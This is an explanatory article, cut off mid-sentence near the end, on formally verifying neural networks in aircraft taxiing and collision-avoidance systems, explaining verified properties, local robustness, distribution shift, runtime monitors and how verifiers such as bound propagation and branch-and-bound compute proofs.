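# Formal verification of neural networks in safety-critical systems and its limits for runtime anomaly detection

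## Perception networks, proofs and monitors: the background

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Engineers have long used such proofs for chips and for conventional software whose failure could kill people. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to do the same for perception networks, which turn sensor data, such as camera images, into estimates that the rest of an aircraft or car acts on. The proof is completed before the vehicle enters service. A runtime monitor is a component that checks inputs, internal values or outputs while the vehicle is moving, and it can reject a prediction that looks abnormal. Safety engineers are interested in both because a proof covers only inputs specified in advance, and vehicles encounter other inputs on roads and runways.

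### From the runway to the steering

Much of this research uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the ground. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu et al., 2020) describes it as a product of Assured Autonomy, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA. The network uses each picture from a forward-facing camera on the right wing to estimate the cross-track error (the aircraft's distance in metres from the centre line) and the heading error (the angle between the aircraft's nose and the line). A hand-written controller converts these two numbers into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 m of the line.

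Everything after the network is simple enough to write down. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives this steering rule for a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 metres per second:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

Here p is the estimated cross-track position, θ the estimated heading error and φ the steering angle. Two more equations move the aircraft forward by one time step Δt, at speed v, with L the distance between the front and rear wheels:

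p ← p + vΔt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Suppose the aircraft is 2 m to one side of the line and pointing straight ahead. Correct estimates give a steering angle of −1.48 degrees, which turns it gently back. If the network returns 0 m, the controller keeps the wheel straight and the aircraft stays 2 m off the line. If the network returns −2 m, the aircraft turns away from the line, and the camera takes its next picture from a worse position. Engineers call this a closed loop because each output changes the inputs that follow. A single bad estimate usually does little harm because a new one soon replaces it, but a run of errors in the same direction can take the aircraft off the taxiway.

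The camera is difficult to model, and nobody has an equation for it comparable to the two above. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues treat it as a random map from positions to images (*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, 2023), because the same spot on the same taxiway produces many different images depending on light, weather and the state of the lens. The difficulty extends beyond aircraft, since adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance in cars on sale today have much the same structure (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, 2025).

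TaxiNet is a prototype that Boeing never meant to deploy, but the company has kept working on automated taxiing. Boeing (2025) describes a single-engine Cessna taxiing on a runway at a NASA facility in California, with its pilots largely hands-off, while engineers sent digital commands from a nearby trailer. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports demonstrations of taxiing based on machine learning under a joint project with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which aims to determine what regulators should require of such systems.

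### What the network computes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers and produces another list, with one neuron producing each number in the new list. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a neuron as taking a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers and applying a fixed function to it. The most important such function for verification is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

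Suppose a neuron has two input pixels of brightness 0.2 and 0.9, with weights of 3 and −1. The sum is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, so the ReLU outputs 0. If the first pixel brightens to 0.5, the sum becomes 0.6, and the ReLU outputs 0.6. The neuron is either off or on, and in each state its output is a linear function of its inputs. A network of ReLUs is therefore piecewise linear. This makes exact proof possible in principle, but the proof can take a lot of computation, since 32 ReLUs have about 4.3 billion on-off patterns (although no input can produce many of them).

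The figure of 32 comes from a real network. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, built a taxiing network deliberately small enough for a verifier, a program that tries to prove a property of a network or find an input that violates it. They cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, then shrank each colour picture from 200 × 360 pixels to a grey one of 8 × 16, or 128 numbers, by averaging the brightest pixels in each block, which preserves the painted line. The version of TaxiNet that Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed has 24 layers and takes the full colour picture, or 216,000 numbers. It also uses a different unit, the ELU, which follows a curve for negative inputs, and they give this as one reason they could not apply off-the-shelf checks. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020)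 describes an even larger industrial taxiing network, with on the order of 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. A theorem about the 128-pixel network does not apply to either of the larger ones, even though all three do the same job.

Engineers collect images together with the correct answers, and a training program adjusts the network's weights until its outputs fit those answers. Beforehand, the engineers divide the images into three sets. The program uses the training set to adjust the weights, and the engineers use a validation set to guide choices during development. They keep a test set out of the process to get an unbiased final score. The usual score for a classifier is test accuracy, the share of test images with a correct output. The usual score for a network that returns distances and angles is an average error. On 11,108 images, the TaxiNet of Păsăreanu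 and colleagues was off by an average of 1.185 m and 7.86 degrees.

### Why a good score is weak evidence about rare inputs

Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. When Păsăreanu and colleagues sorted the same 11,108 images into three classes by heading, the network classified 70% of them correctly. By their counts, it was right for 96% of the images in one class but only 52% in another. Such differences are easy to detect because each class contains thousands of images.

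Rare conditions are harder to test. If a combination of light and surface occurs in one image out of 10,000, a test set of 11,108 independently drawn images will contain about one example on average, and roughly one time in three it will contain none. The network's output on one image changes the score by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. Even zero failures in 11,108 independent images would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of one in 3,700, which is about one wrong estimate an hour for a camera that takes one picture a second. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the test images come from the same source as the images the camera will take in flight.

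Fremont and colleagues showed that the missing conditions can be ordinary. They ran TaxiNet more than 4,000 times in a flight simulator, varying the time of day, clouds, rain and starting position. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 m of the line in ten seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. It did so in 55.2% of runs, and in 9.1% it left the runway. Some failures occurred in the early morning, when the light was too dim, and others about 1,450 m down the runway, where a crossing runway obscured the markings. On clear afternoons, performance rose and fell as the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image, and these swings disappeared when the team turned off shadows in the simulator. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true values, every failing run they retried met the requirement, so the fault lay in perception and not in steering. Retraining on more varied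 images raised the success rate to as much as 86%, which the team called clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

The small network of Julian and colleagues looked far better at first. In 400 simulated runs under four kinds of cloud, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. The team then searched for image disturbances that would make the network fail. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of at most 0.028 per pixel, chosen afresh at each of 26 steps, was enough to take the aircraft more than 10 m off the centreline. These disturbances were chosen to cause failure, so the result is a worst case, not a forecast. But real taxiways have skid marks, puddles and spots of paint, and the 400 runs gave no evidence about how the network handles them.

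### Testing, proof and monitoring

Testing means running the network or the whole vehicle on some inputs before release and comparing the results with the right answers. It works on systems of any size and finds faults, as the shadow example shows, but it gives no guarantee about inputs that nobody tried.

A proof guarantees that a property holds for every input in a specified set. For the 128-pixel network, the set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 0.02 in each pixel. Even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2¹²⁸ such images, a number with 39 digits, so testing them all would be impossible. A verifier can check the whole set at once and, if the property is false, can produce an image that violates it.

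To verify a network over a set of inputs, someone must first define that set mathematically. This is easy for a bound on pixel changes but hard for "all pictures of a wet taxiway". The workshop report *Science of Safe AI* (2025) notes that properties concerning the meaning of a scene typically have no analytical form, and names this as a basic weakness of formal verification, alongside its trouble with large networks. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only once engineers have connected it to the requirements of the surrounding system. For example, a bound on how far the cross-track estimate can move is of little use until someone has worked out how much movement the steering can tolerate.

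The main advantage of monitoring is that it checks the inputs that actually arrive, foreseen or not, but it has to do so without knowing the correct answer. Cheng and colleagues explain that conventional runtime checking can often measure the system's state and compare it with the specification, but if a perception network misses a pedestrian, there is no record on board that a pedestrian was there. Monitors have to rely on indirect signs, such as disagreement with a second sensor, an object that jumps impossibly far between frames, or a pattern of internal values that the training data never produced. They also have to be quick. At ten frames a second, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 2 m between frames, so it travels 10 m if a monitor waits five frames before raising an alarm.

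An alarm is useful only if a fallback can take over, meaning a simpler, trusted function or manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a set of slides on monitors for a neural network used in aircraft taxiing, lists both keeping the aircraft on the runway and minimising unnecessary stops there as aims. These aims conflict because a stricter monitor misses fewer bad estimates but raises more false alarms. The slides also raise a more basic doubt about whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network they guard; if they can't, adding these components only moves the verification problem from the network to the monitors and backups.

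### How the inputs can change

Using test scores to predict a network's performance in operation assumes that future images will resemble past ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues state explicitly that their analysis assumes the distribution of inputs stays fixed over time. This assumption fails under distribution shift, when the data met in operation differ from the data used for training and testing. There are several kinds of shift, and they matter differently for proofs and for monitors. If x is an image and y is the correct answer, then p(x) describes how often each image occurs, and p(y|x) describes which answer is correct for it.

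In a covariate shift, the inputs look different, so p(x) changes, but p(y|x) stays the same. The standard example, also used in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), is a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night. The centre line is still 2 m to the left, but it looks different. A blurred lens or fog thicker than the designers allowed for has the same effect.

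A semantic shift introduces new content. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a bicycle in front of a system that has no bicycle category. The correct answer is not among the network's possible outputs, so *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) holds that the model should make no prediction. TaxiNet cannot abstain, and it returns a distance and an angle for every picture, including one of a fuel truck parked on the line.

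In a concept shift, the relation between image and answer changes, but p(x) need not. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, imagine a driving system in which a later policy divides the single category "vehicle" into passenger, commercial and emergency vehicles because each calls for a different response. The street itself looks the same as before. On an aircraft, a mechanic could cause something very similar by refitting the camera half a metre further out along the wing, since the same picture would then correspond to a different distance from the line.

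Lamaakal and colleagues prove that a pure shift of this kind cannot be detected from the images alone. If the old situation and the new one produce the same images with the same probabilities, any alarm rule based on those images will fire equally often in both. If both situations are equally likely beforehand, even the best rule for telling them apart is wrong half the time. Detecting the change requires other information, such as a few freshly labelled images or a note in the maintenance log.

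The literature uses these terms loosely. Hodge and colleagues use "semantic shift" as an umbrella term that includes concept shift, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that computer vision researchers often treat the two as the same. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reserves "semantic shift" for classes that were absent from training. This narrower sense is better for safety work because a monitor that examines images may detect an object from a new class, such as a bicycle, but cannot detect a pure concept shift.

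Unlike a test score, a proof does not depend on the input distribution p(x), so no change in p(x) can make it false. Suppose a verifier has shown that the network's estimate stays between 1.5 and 2.5 m for every image close to a certain daytime photograph. The proof still holds at midnight, but it is irrelevant then because none of the images reaching the camera are close to that photograph. If a mechanic moves the camera, the new images may fall inside the verified set and the proof will still hold, but 2 m will no longer be the right answer. These cases raise the question of whether a proof made before release provides any information about an input that nobody foresaw.

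## What a verified property says

Whether a proof helps with an input that nobody foresaw depends on how the engineers stated the property. A property of a network f consists of an input set X and a set Y of acceptable outputs. It holds if every input in X gives an output in Y:

for all x ∈ X: f(x) ∈ Y

*SpecRepair* (2021) uses this notation. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues call X a precondition and Y a postcondition, the terms used in conventional software verification.

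For example, a single neuron might take two input pixels, a and b, and output max(0, 3a − b). If X contains every pair with a between 0.1 and 0.3 and b between 0.8 and 1, the output is largest when a is 0.3 and b is 0.8, which gives 3 × 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.1. If Y contains every output up to 0.1, this one calculation proves that the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in X. If the limit were 0.05, the property would be false, with the pair (0.3, 0.8) as a counterexample. The pair (0.5, 0.8) gives an output of 0.7, but this does not contradict the proof, because the pair is outside X.

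Engineers can make any property easier to prove by shrinking the input set X or enlarging the allowed output set Y, but the proof then guarantees less. If X is empty, every property holds. Calling a network "verified" therefore means little unless the reader knows both sets.

### Collision avoidance with five inputs

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft when to turn away from an intruder. Its developers built it around a lookup table that maps sensor measurements to advisories, but the table needs over 2 GB of memory, which is a concern for certified avionics hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 MB. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) wrote ten properties for these networks and tried to prove them with a verifier.

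Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five numbers:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the aircraft's nose, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft in feet per second

Two further quantities, the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), determine which of the 45 networks is in use. The network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

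Katz and colleagues' third property, φ₃, is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. In symbols, the input set X₃ contains all inputs with

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

and the property is

for all x ∈ X₃: f_COC(x) > min{f_WL(x), f_WR(x), f_SL(x), f_SR(x)}

where each subscript names an advisory. All the bounds have a physical meaning. The intruder is between about 460 and 550 m away and within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, its heading is within 2.4 degrees of directly opposite, and both aircraft are flying at more than 290 metres per second. An air-traffic expert who knows nothing about neural networks could check whether this describes a head-on encounter. The verifier proved φ₃ for all 42 networks on which Katz and colleagues tested it.

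### Property, requirement and safety

The property φ₃ is easy to confuse with the requirement it represents, that the system must never report a clear path when an intruder is approaching head-on. It is also easy to confuse with safety, which here means that the aircraft do not collide.

The property is weaker than the requirement. Angles in ACAS Xu run from −π to π, so the condition ψ ≥ 3.10 covers headings on only one side of directly opposite. An intruder whose heading is one degree to the other side has a ψ of about −3.12 and lies outside X₃, although the danger is practically the same. The property also doesn't restrict which way the aircraft turns, so a network that always advised "strong left" would satisfy it.

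Even the full requirement would not be enough to ensure safety. At the speeds in X₃, the aircraft close the gap between them in less than a second, and in that time a strong turn moves an aircraft only about 7 m sideways. Avoiding a collision therefore depends on advisories issued when the intruder was much further away. Katz and colleagues left verifying that the networks' advisories avoid collisions to future work. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) lists three components of a typical verification problem: a system, the environment in which it operates, and a specification. φ₃ has no environment in this sense because it does not model the motion of either aircraft.

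A false property does not always mean a faulty network. Property φ₂ is that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is at least 17 km away and much slower. It was false for 35 of the 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even if that was a turn. Property φ₈ concerns a network used when vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", and it allows only "weak left" or "clear of conflict". The verifier found a counterexample to this property too, but here the network's output differed from the lookup table, so the developers planned to retrain the network. Because the verifier gave the same answer in both cases, people had to decide whether the property or the network was at fault.

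For perception networks, the safety of the whole vehicle can be easier to write down than the correct behaviour of the network. Seshia and colleagues give the example of automatic emergency braking, where the objective fits on one line:

G [car moving ⇒ dist(car, obstacle) > Δ]

G means "at all times" and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula uses positions and a distance, which an engineer can define, but the braking system's network receives only pixels. Seshia and colleagues had no general way to derive a specification for the network from this formula. Their earlier work derived constraints on the network's inputs, but these only showed where to search for counterexamples.

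### Local robustness

Researchers who verify image classifiers usually fall back on a property that requires no description of the scene. They choose an image x that a person has labelled, and measure how far another image x′ is from it by the largest change in any single pixel:

‖x − x′‖∞ = maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

A network is locally robust at x, at distance ε, if it gives the same label to every x′ with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖∞ is the maximum norm. A network can be robust in this sense and still give the wrong label throughout the set, so someone also has to check the label for x.

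Digital cameras usually record brightness in 256 levels, from 0 to 255. At a distance of 2/255, each pixel may move up or down by at most two levels. For a picture of 128 pixels, the resulting set contains about one in 10²¹⁹ of all possible pictures and leaves out some ordinary changes. If the sun comes out and every pixel brightens by ten levels, the new image is at a distance of 10/255 and the proof no longer applies. A slight camera movement can also shift the edge of a white line by one pixel, which most people would not notice. If the asphalt has brightness 40 and the paint 200, the pixels along the edge change by 160 levels, which is 80 times the permitted amount.

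A proof at this distance would not have ruled out Julian and colleagues' image disturbances either, because they changed pixels by up to about seven levels.

Increasing ε cannot solve the problem of the shifted edge. Covering the shift would take an ε of 160/255, or about 0.63, but once ε reaches 0.5 a network cannot be robust at any two images it labels differently. Every image lies within 0.5 of a uniform mid-grey picture, so the sets around a photograph of a runway and a photograph of a forest both contain that picture, and the network can give it only one label.

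A classifier cannot be robust at every possible image and still distinguish a runway from a forest. A long series of steps, each changing every pixel by at most 2/255, can turn the runway photograph into the forest photograph. If no step may change the label, both photographs must have the same one. Katz and colleagues defined a less strict version of global robustness, in which a small change in the input may change each score only slightly. They could prove it only for small networks, partly because the verifier has to analyze two copies of the network at once.

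Small pixel changes remain a common test for image networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark of small colour photographs with a distance of 1/255, and one of traffic signs with distances from 1 to 15, apparently in brightness levels. The largest distance would include the sunlight example but not the shifted edge. Properties can be richer when the inputs are physical measurements. A benchmark from Collins Aerospace uses networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. Some of its properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range when the readings lie in given ranges, much as φ₃ constrains the scores of an advisory.

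### The case against proofs for images

These limits suggest a general argument against relying on proofs for perception networks:

1. A proof covers only the inputs in X.
2. No formula over pixels picks out a set such as "images that show a runway".
3. Engineers therefore use small sets around images they already have, and these sets contain few of the images that the camera will take later.
4. So a proof gives no information about most of what will arrive.

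The opening premise follows from the definition of a property, but it matters only if X excludes some inputs. X₃, the input set for φ₃, is by volume about one part in 40 million of the range that Katz and colleagues used for φ₇, their broadest property. Volume is a poor measure of importance, though, because the head-on encounters in X₃ are rare and dangerous. φ₇ covers the full range of all five inputs for one network, but the verifier timed out on it.

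With only five inputs, however, complete coverage is possible. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, round each measurement to the nearest value in the lookup table before it reaches the network. Their table has 32 distances, 41 values for each of the two angles and four for each speed, so the network can receive only 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 different inputs. They ran the larger of their two networks on all of them in 0.87 seconds, and the outputs are enough to determine whether any property of the form defined above holds.

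The result applies only to the network together with the rounding step. Because the table's angles are nine degrees apart, the network gives the same output for an intruder dead ahead and one four degrees to the side. Jia and Rinard had to train their own networks on an open-source version of the system, because the original developers could not release their training data for regulatory reasons. Even so, the objection holds for systems like ACAS Xu. It does not apply to cameras, because checking every black-and-white picture of 128 pixels at the same speed would take about 10²⁵ years.

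Another advantage of ACAS Xu is that engineers can compare the network's answers with those in the lookup table. If they trust the table, they do not need a formula for good advice. Jia and Rinard's networks chose the same advisory as the table for 96.87% and 98.54% of its entries, so even the better one disagreed with it in about 12,600 places. A handful of properties like φ₃ could easily miss these. The developers computed the table from a mathematical model of how aircraft move and how quickly they respond to advisories, so if that model is wrong, a network that matches the table perfectly is wrong too. For a network that uses camera images, the closest equivalent to the table is a set of labelled photographs, which leaves out almost every picture the camera could take.

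### Describing a scene in pixels

Several papers support the premise that no formula picks out runway images. Seshia and colleagues consider it very hard, if not impossible, to write a formal specification for a network that imitates human perception. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) argue that specifying the right inputs by hand is no easier than programming a solution to the whole problem, and engineers train networks because they cannot program one. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) makes the related point that the lack of specifications for models learned from data has held back a general language for stating their properties.

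Cheng, Huang and colleagues ran into this problem in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*. They wanted to prove that a network from Audi, which reads camera images and computes where a car should drive next, never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. But they found it practically impossible to express "the road bends to the right" as constraints on pixels. When they let X contain every combination of pixel values, the verifier always found counterexamples that experts rejected as irrelevant, such as images without any texture.

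To solve this, they trained a second, smaller network to recognise right-hand bends from internal values of the main network close to its output. The verifier then has to show that no combination of these values makes the second network report a right-hand bend while the main network suggests steering far left. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) develops a similar idea, called specification networks, and suggests that regulators could provide these networks as references.

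Strictly, then, the premise is too strong, because the second network is a formula that picks out images of right-hand bends, although it is too long for anyone to compare with the meaning of "right-hand bend". But the second network can be wrong. Cheng and colleagues write γ for the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend and the second network misses it, and their guarantee holds only with probability 1 − γ. Engineers have to estimate γ from sample images, so an unfamiliar kind of road can make the estimate wrong.

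Using images from one stretch of a German motorway, Cheng and colleagues proved the property about steering far left for the Audi network, but could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend. The proof holds only if the network's internal values stay within limits derived from the training data, so a monitor has to check them during driving. For some other conditions, such as traffic in the adjacent lanes, the second network did little better than chance. The researchers suspect that the main network discards information it does not need, so its last layers no longer contain information about neighbouring cars.

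### How many future images the sets contain

Geng and colleagues tested the premise about small sets on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. For every digit, even the two most similar images differed in at least one pixel by well over 0.05, the largest distance in the 2021 verification competition. Neighbourhoods around the training images covered 0% of the test images. Larger neighbourhoods soon include images that the network misclassifies. For example, it classified an altered copy of one training image of a 1, at a distance of 0.2 from the original, as an 8.

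Consecutive video frames may be much closer together than two people's handwritten digits. But photographs also contain sharp edges, and the calculation for the white line suggests that a small camera movement is enough to leave the set.

The sets can also be defined by the network's internal values instead of by closeness to known images. Geng and colleagues recorded which neurons were on, and which were off, in at least 99% of the training images of a 1. A verifier then proved that the network classifies every input with this pattern as a 1, however far it is from any training image. The pattern covered 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. This is a large improvement, but whether an image belongs to the set now depends on the network's internal values and not on what the image shows. If a photograph of a lamp post produced the same pattern, the proof would guarantee that the network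 calls it a 1. Other researchers define X through changes in weather, viewpoint or scene, which keeps the set connected to the world outside the network.

The conclusion therefore holds for local robustness around known images, but not for every property of an image network. The network may still succeed on images outside X, but the proof gives no reason to expect that it will.

A defender of local robustness could still argue that it indicates broader reliability. A network that keeps its answer steady around a thousand test images may have learned something more general about runways, and so may cope better with rain or dusk. No proof of local robustness can establish this, because it is a claim about how trained networks tend to behave. A network that gives every image the same label is useless, yet it is locally robust everywhere. Geng and colleagues' figures do not test the claim either,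 since they measure how many images the sets contain, not how reliable the network is outside them. One could test it by taking networks with similar ordinary accuracy but different amounts of proved robustness and comparing their errors in conditions absent from their training data.

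## How a proof is computed and how large a network it can cover

A property covers more inputs than anyone could test, so a verifier has to calculate with whole sets of inputs at once. Some ways of doing this are fast and imprecise, while others are exact and can take very long. A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is large enough to show the difference:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

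y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose both inputs range from −1 to 1, and an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 3, or the stronger claim that it never exceeds 2.5. Both claims are true because the maximum is 2, which the network reaches, for example, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where each ReLU outputs 1. For a real network, nobody knows the maximum beforehand.

### Interval bounds

The method that needs the least computation keeps only a lowest and a highest possible value for each neuron. Here x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2. Adding these two ranges puts y between 0 and 4, which proves neither claim.

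The limit of 4 is too high because h₁ can only be 2 if x₂ is 1, and h₂ can only be 2 if x₂ is −1. Interval arithmetic treats the two sums as independent. In a deep network the error grows, since each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. However, the method is fast and takes little more computation than running the network a couple of times.

### Linear relaxation

A more precise method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. The sums x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are no problem, but a ReLU has a bend at zero, so the verifier replaces it with a straight line that lies on or above it. For z between −2 and 2, the lowest such line passes through the two ends of the curve:

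ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1

Applying this to both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The method proves y ≤ 3 because x₂ cancels. It cannot prove y ≤ 2.5 because the line equals 1 at z = 0, where the ReLU equals 0.

For a ReLU whose input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the line is u(z − l)/(u − l). If l is at least zero, the ReLU is on for the whole input set and outputs z. If u is at most zero, it is always off and outputs zero. Researchers call both kinds of ReLU stable, and bounding them loses no precision. Only unstable ReLUs, which are on for some inputs in the set and off for others, make the bound loose.

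A lower limit on y requires a line below each ReLU. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 works, but the slope affects how tight the limit is. With α = 1 for both ReLUs, the limit is y ≥ 2x₁, which can be as low as −2, while α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, the true minimum. In a network with thousands of ReLUs, a technique called α-CROWN searches for good slopes, much as training searches for good weights. Interval bounds and linear relaxation both work through the network layer by layer, and methods that do this are called bound propagation.

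### Branch-and-bound

A verifier can get a tighter bound on y by dividing the input set into parts and bounding y in each one. A good place to divide the set is where a ReLU switches on or off. Suppose the verifier first divides it by the sign of x₁ + x₂.

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, then h₁ is 0 and the relaxation of h₂ gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which is at most 2. This part needs no more work.
- If x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, then h₁ equals x₁ + x₂ and the limit is y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1. This is 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1, no better than before, so the verifier divides this part again by the sign of x₁ − x₂. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then y = x₁ + x₂, which is also at most 2.

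The limit is 2 in all three parts, so y ≤ 2 for every input. Two ReLUs have four combinations of signs, but the verifier had to check only three parts because the bound settled one of them early. In a large network, whether the calculation finishes depends on reducing the number of parts this way.

The conditions that define a part can also tighten the bounds. Where both ReLUs are on, y = 2x₁, so the range −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 alone gives a lower bound of −2. But summing the conditions x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 gives 2x₁ ≥ 0, so y cannot be negative. The β-CROWN technique generalizes this by giving each condition an adjustable multiplier.

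The verifier can also divide the range of an input. If it cuts the range of x₂ into four equal strips and applies the linear relaxation to each, the worst limit is 2.4. With narrower strips, the limit gets closer to 2 but never reaches it. Dividing ranges works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but not for images, because halving the range of each of 128 pixels would produce 2¹²⁸ parts.

| Method | Upper limit on y | Proves y ≤ 3 | Proves y ≤ 2.5 |
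|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 4 | no | no |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | yes | no |
| Linear relaxation on four strips | 2.4 | yes | yes |
| Branch-and-bound on the signs | 2 | yes | yes |

All four methods are sound, meaning that they never declare a false property proved. Interval bounds and linear relaxation on their own are incomplete, because they can fail to prove a true property, as they do with y ≤ 2.5. They should then return "unknown". Branch-and-bound on the signs is complete for ReLU networks, because the number of sign combinations is finite and fixing all the signs leaves a linear programme, which standard algorithms solve exactly. Completeness assumes unlimited time. A complete verifier that runs out of time also returns "unknown".

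If the claim were y ≤ 1.5, no upper limit on y could settle it, but testing x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 would refute it. Many verifiers therefore search for a counterexample before they attempt a proof, but a failed search does not prove the property. SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs, looks for extreme values, and reports a property as true if these values do not violate it. Its developer describes such answers as unsound.

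### Handing the network to a general solver

Engineers can also translate the network and the property into constraints for a general-purpose solver. For an SMT solver, which combines logic with arithmetic, each ReLU becomes "if z ≥ 0 then h = z, otherwise h = 0". The engineer then adds the opposite of the desired claim, such as y > 2.5 when the claim is y ≤ 2.5. If the solver shows that no values satisfy all the constraints, the claim is true.

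If such a solver tries both cases for every ReLU, n ReLUs produce up to 2ⁿ subproblems, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for one ACAS Xu network. Katz and colleagues observed this growth in practice. Their verifier, Reluplex, lets a pair of values temporarily break the rule h = ReLU(z) and then repairs the pair. It splits into two cases only if repeated repairs fail, and many ReLUs never needed a split.

A mixed-integer encoding gives each ReLU a switch b that must be 0 or 1. For z between −2 and 2, the constraints are:

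h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2b, h ≤ z + 2(1 − b)

The constraints force h = z when b = 1 and h = 0 when b = 0. Solvers usually start by letting b take any value from 0 to 1. Adding the last two constraints then gives 2h ≤ z + 2, or h ≤ z/2 + 1, which is the same line as in the linear relaxation.

The number 2 in these constraints comes from the bounds on z. Katz and colleagues used a very large constant in its place when they tested general solvers. With 100 instead of 2, the line becomes h ≤ z/2 + 50 and the limit on y rises from 3 to 101, so the constraints rule out very little until the solver starts fixing switches. Good bounds therefore help even an exact solver. α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines the two techniques described above, tightens the bounds before using this encoding on some smaller networks.

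### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also argued that finding a counterexample is an NP-complete problem. A proposed solution to such a problem is quick to check (here, by running the network on the counterexample), but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

Their argument starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

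s = a + b + (1 − c)

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − s)

If all three parts of the clause are false, s is 0 and the output is 0. If at least one is true, s is 1 or more and the output is exactly 1. A network can contain one such unit for each of n clauses and add up their outputs. The total can reach n exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the total stays below n could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

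One difficulty is that a network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1. If every variable is ½, then s is 1.5 for every clause, so all the clauses appear to be true even if the formula has no solution. Katz and colleagues added a further unit to rule out such values. For a small ε it computes

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

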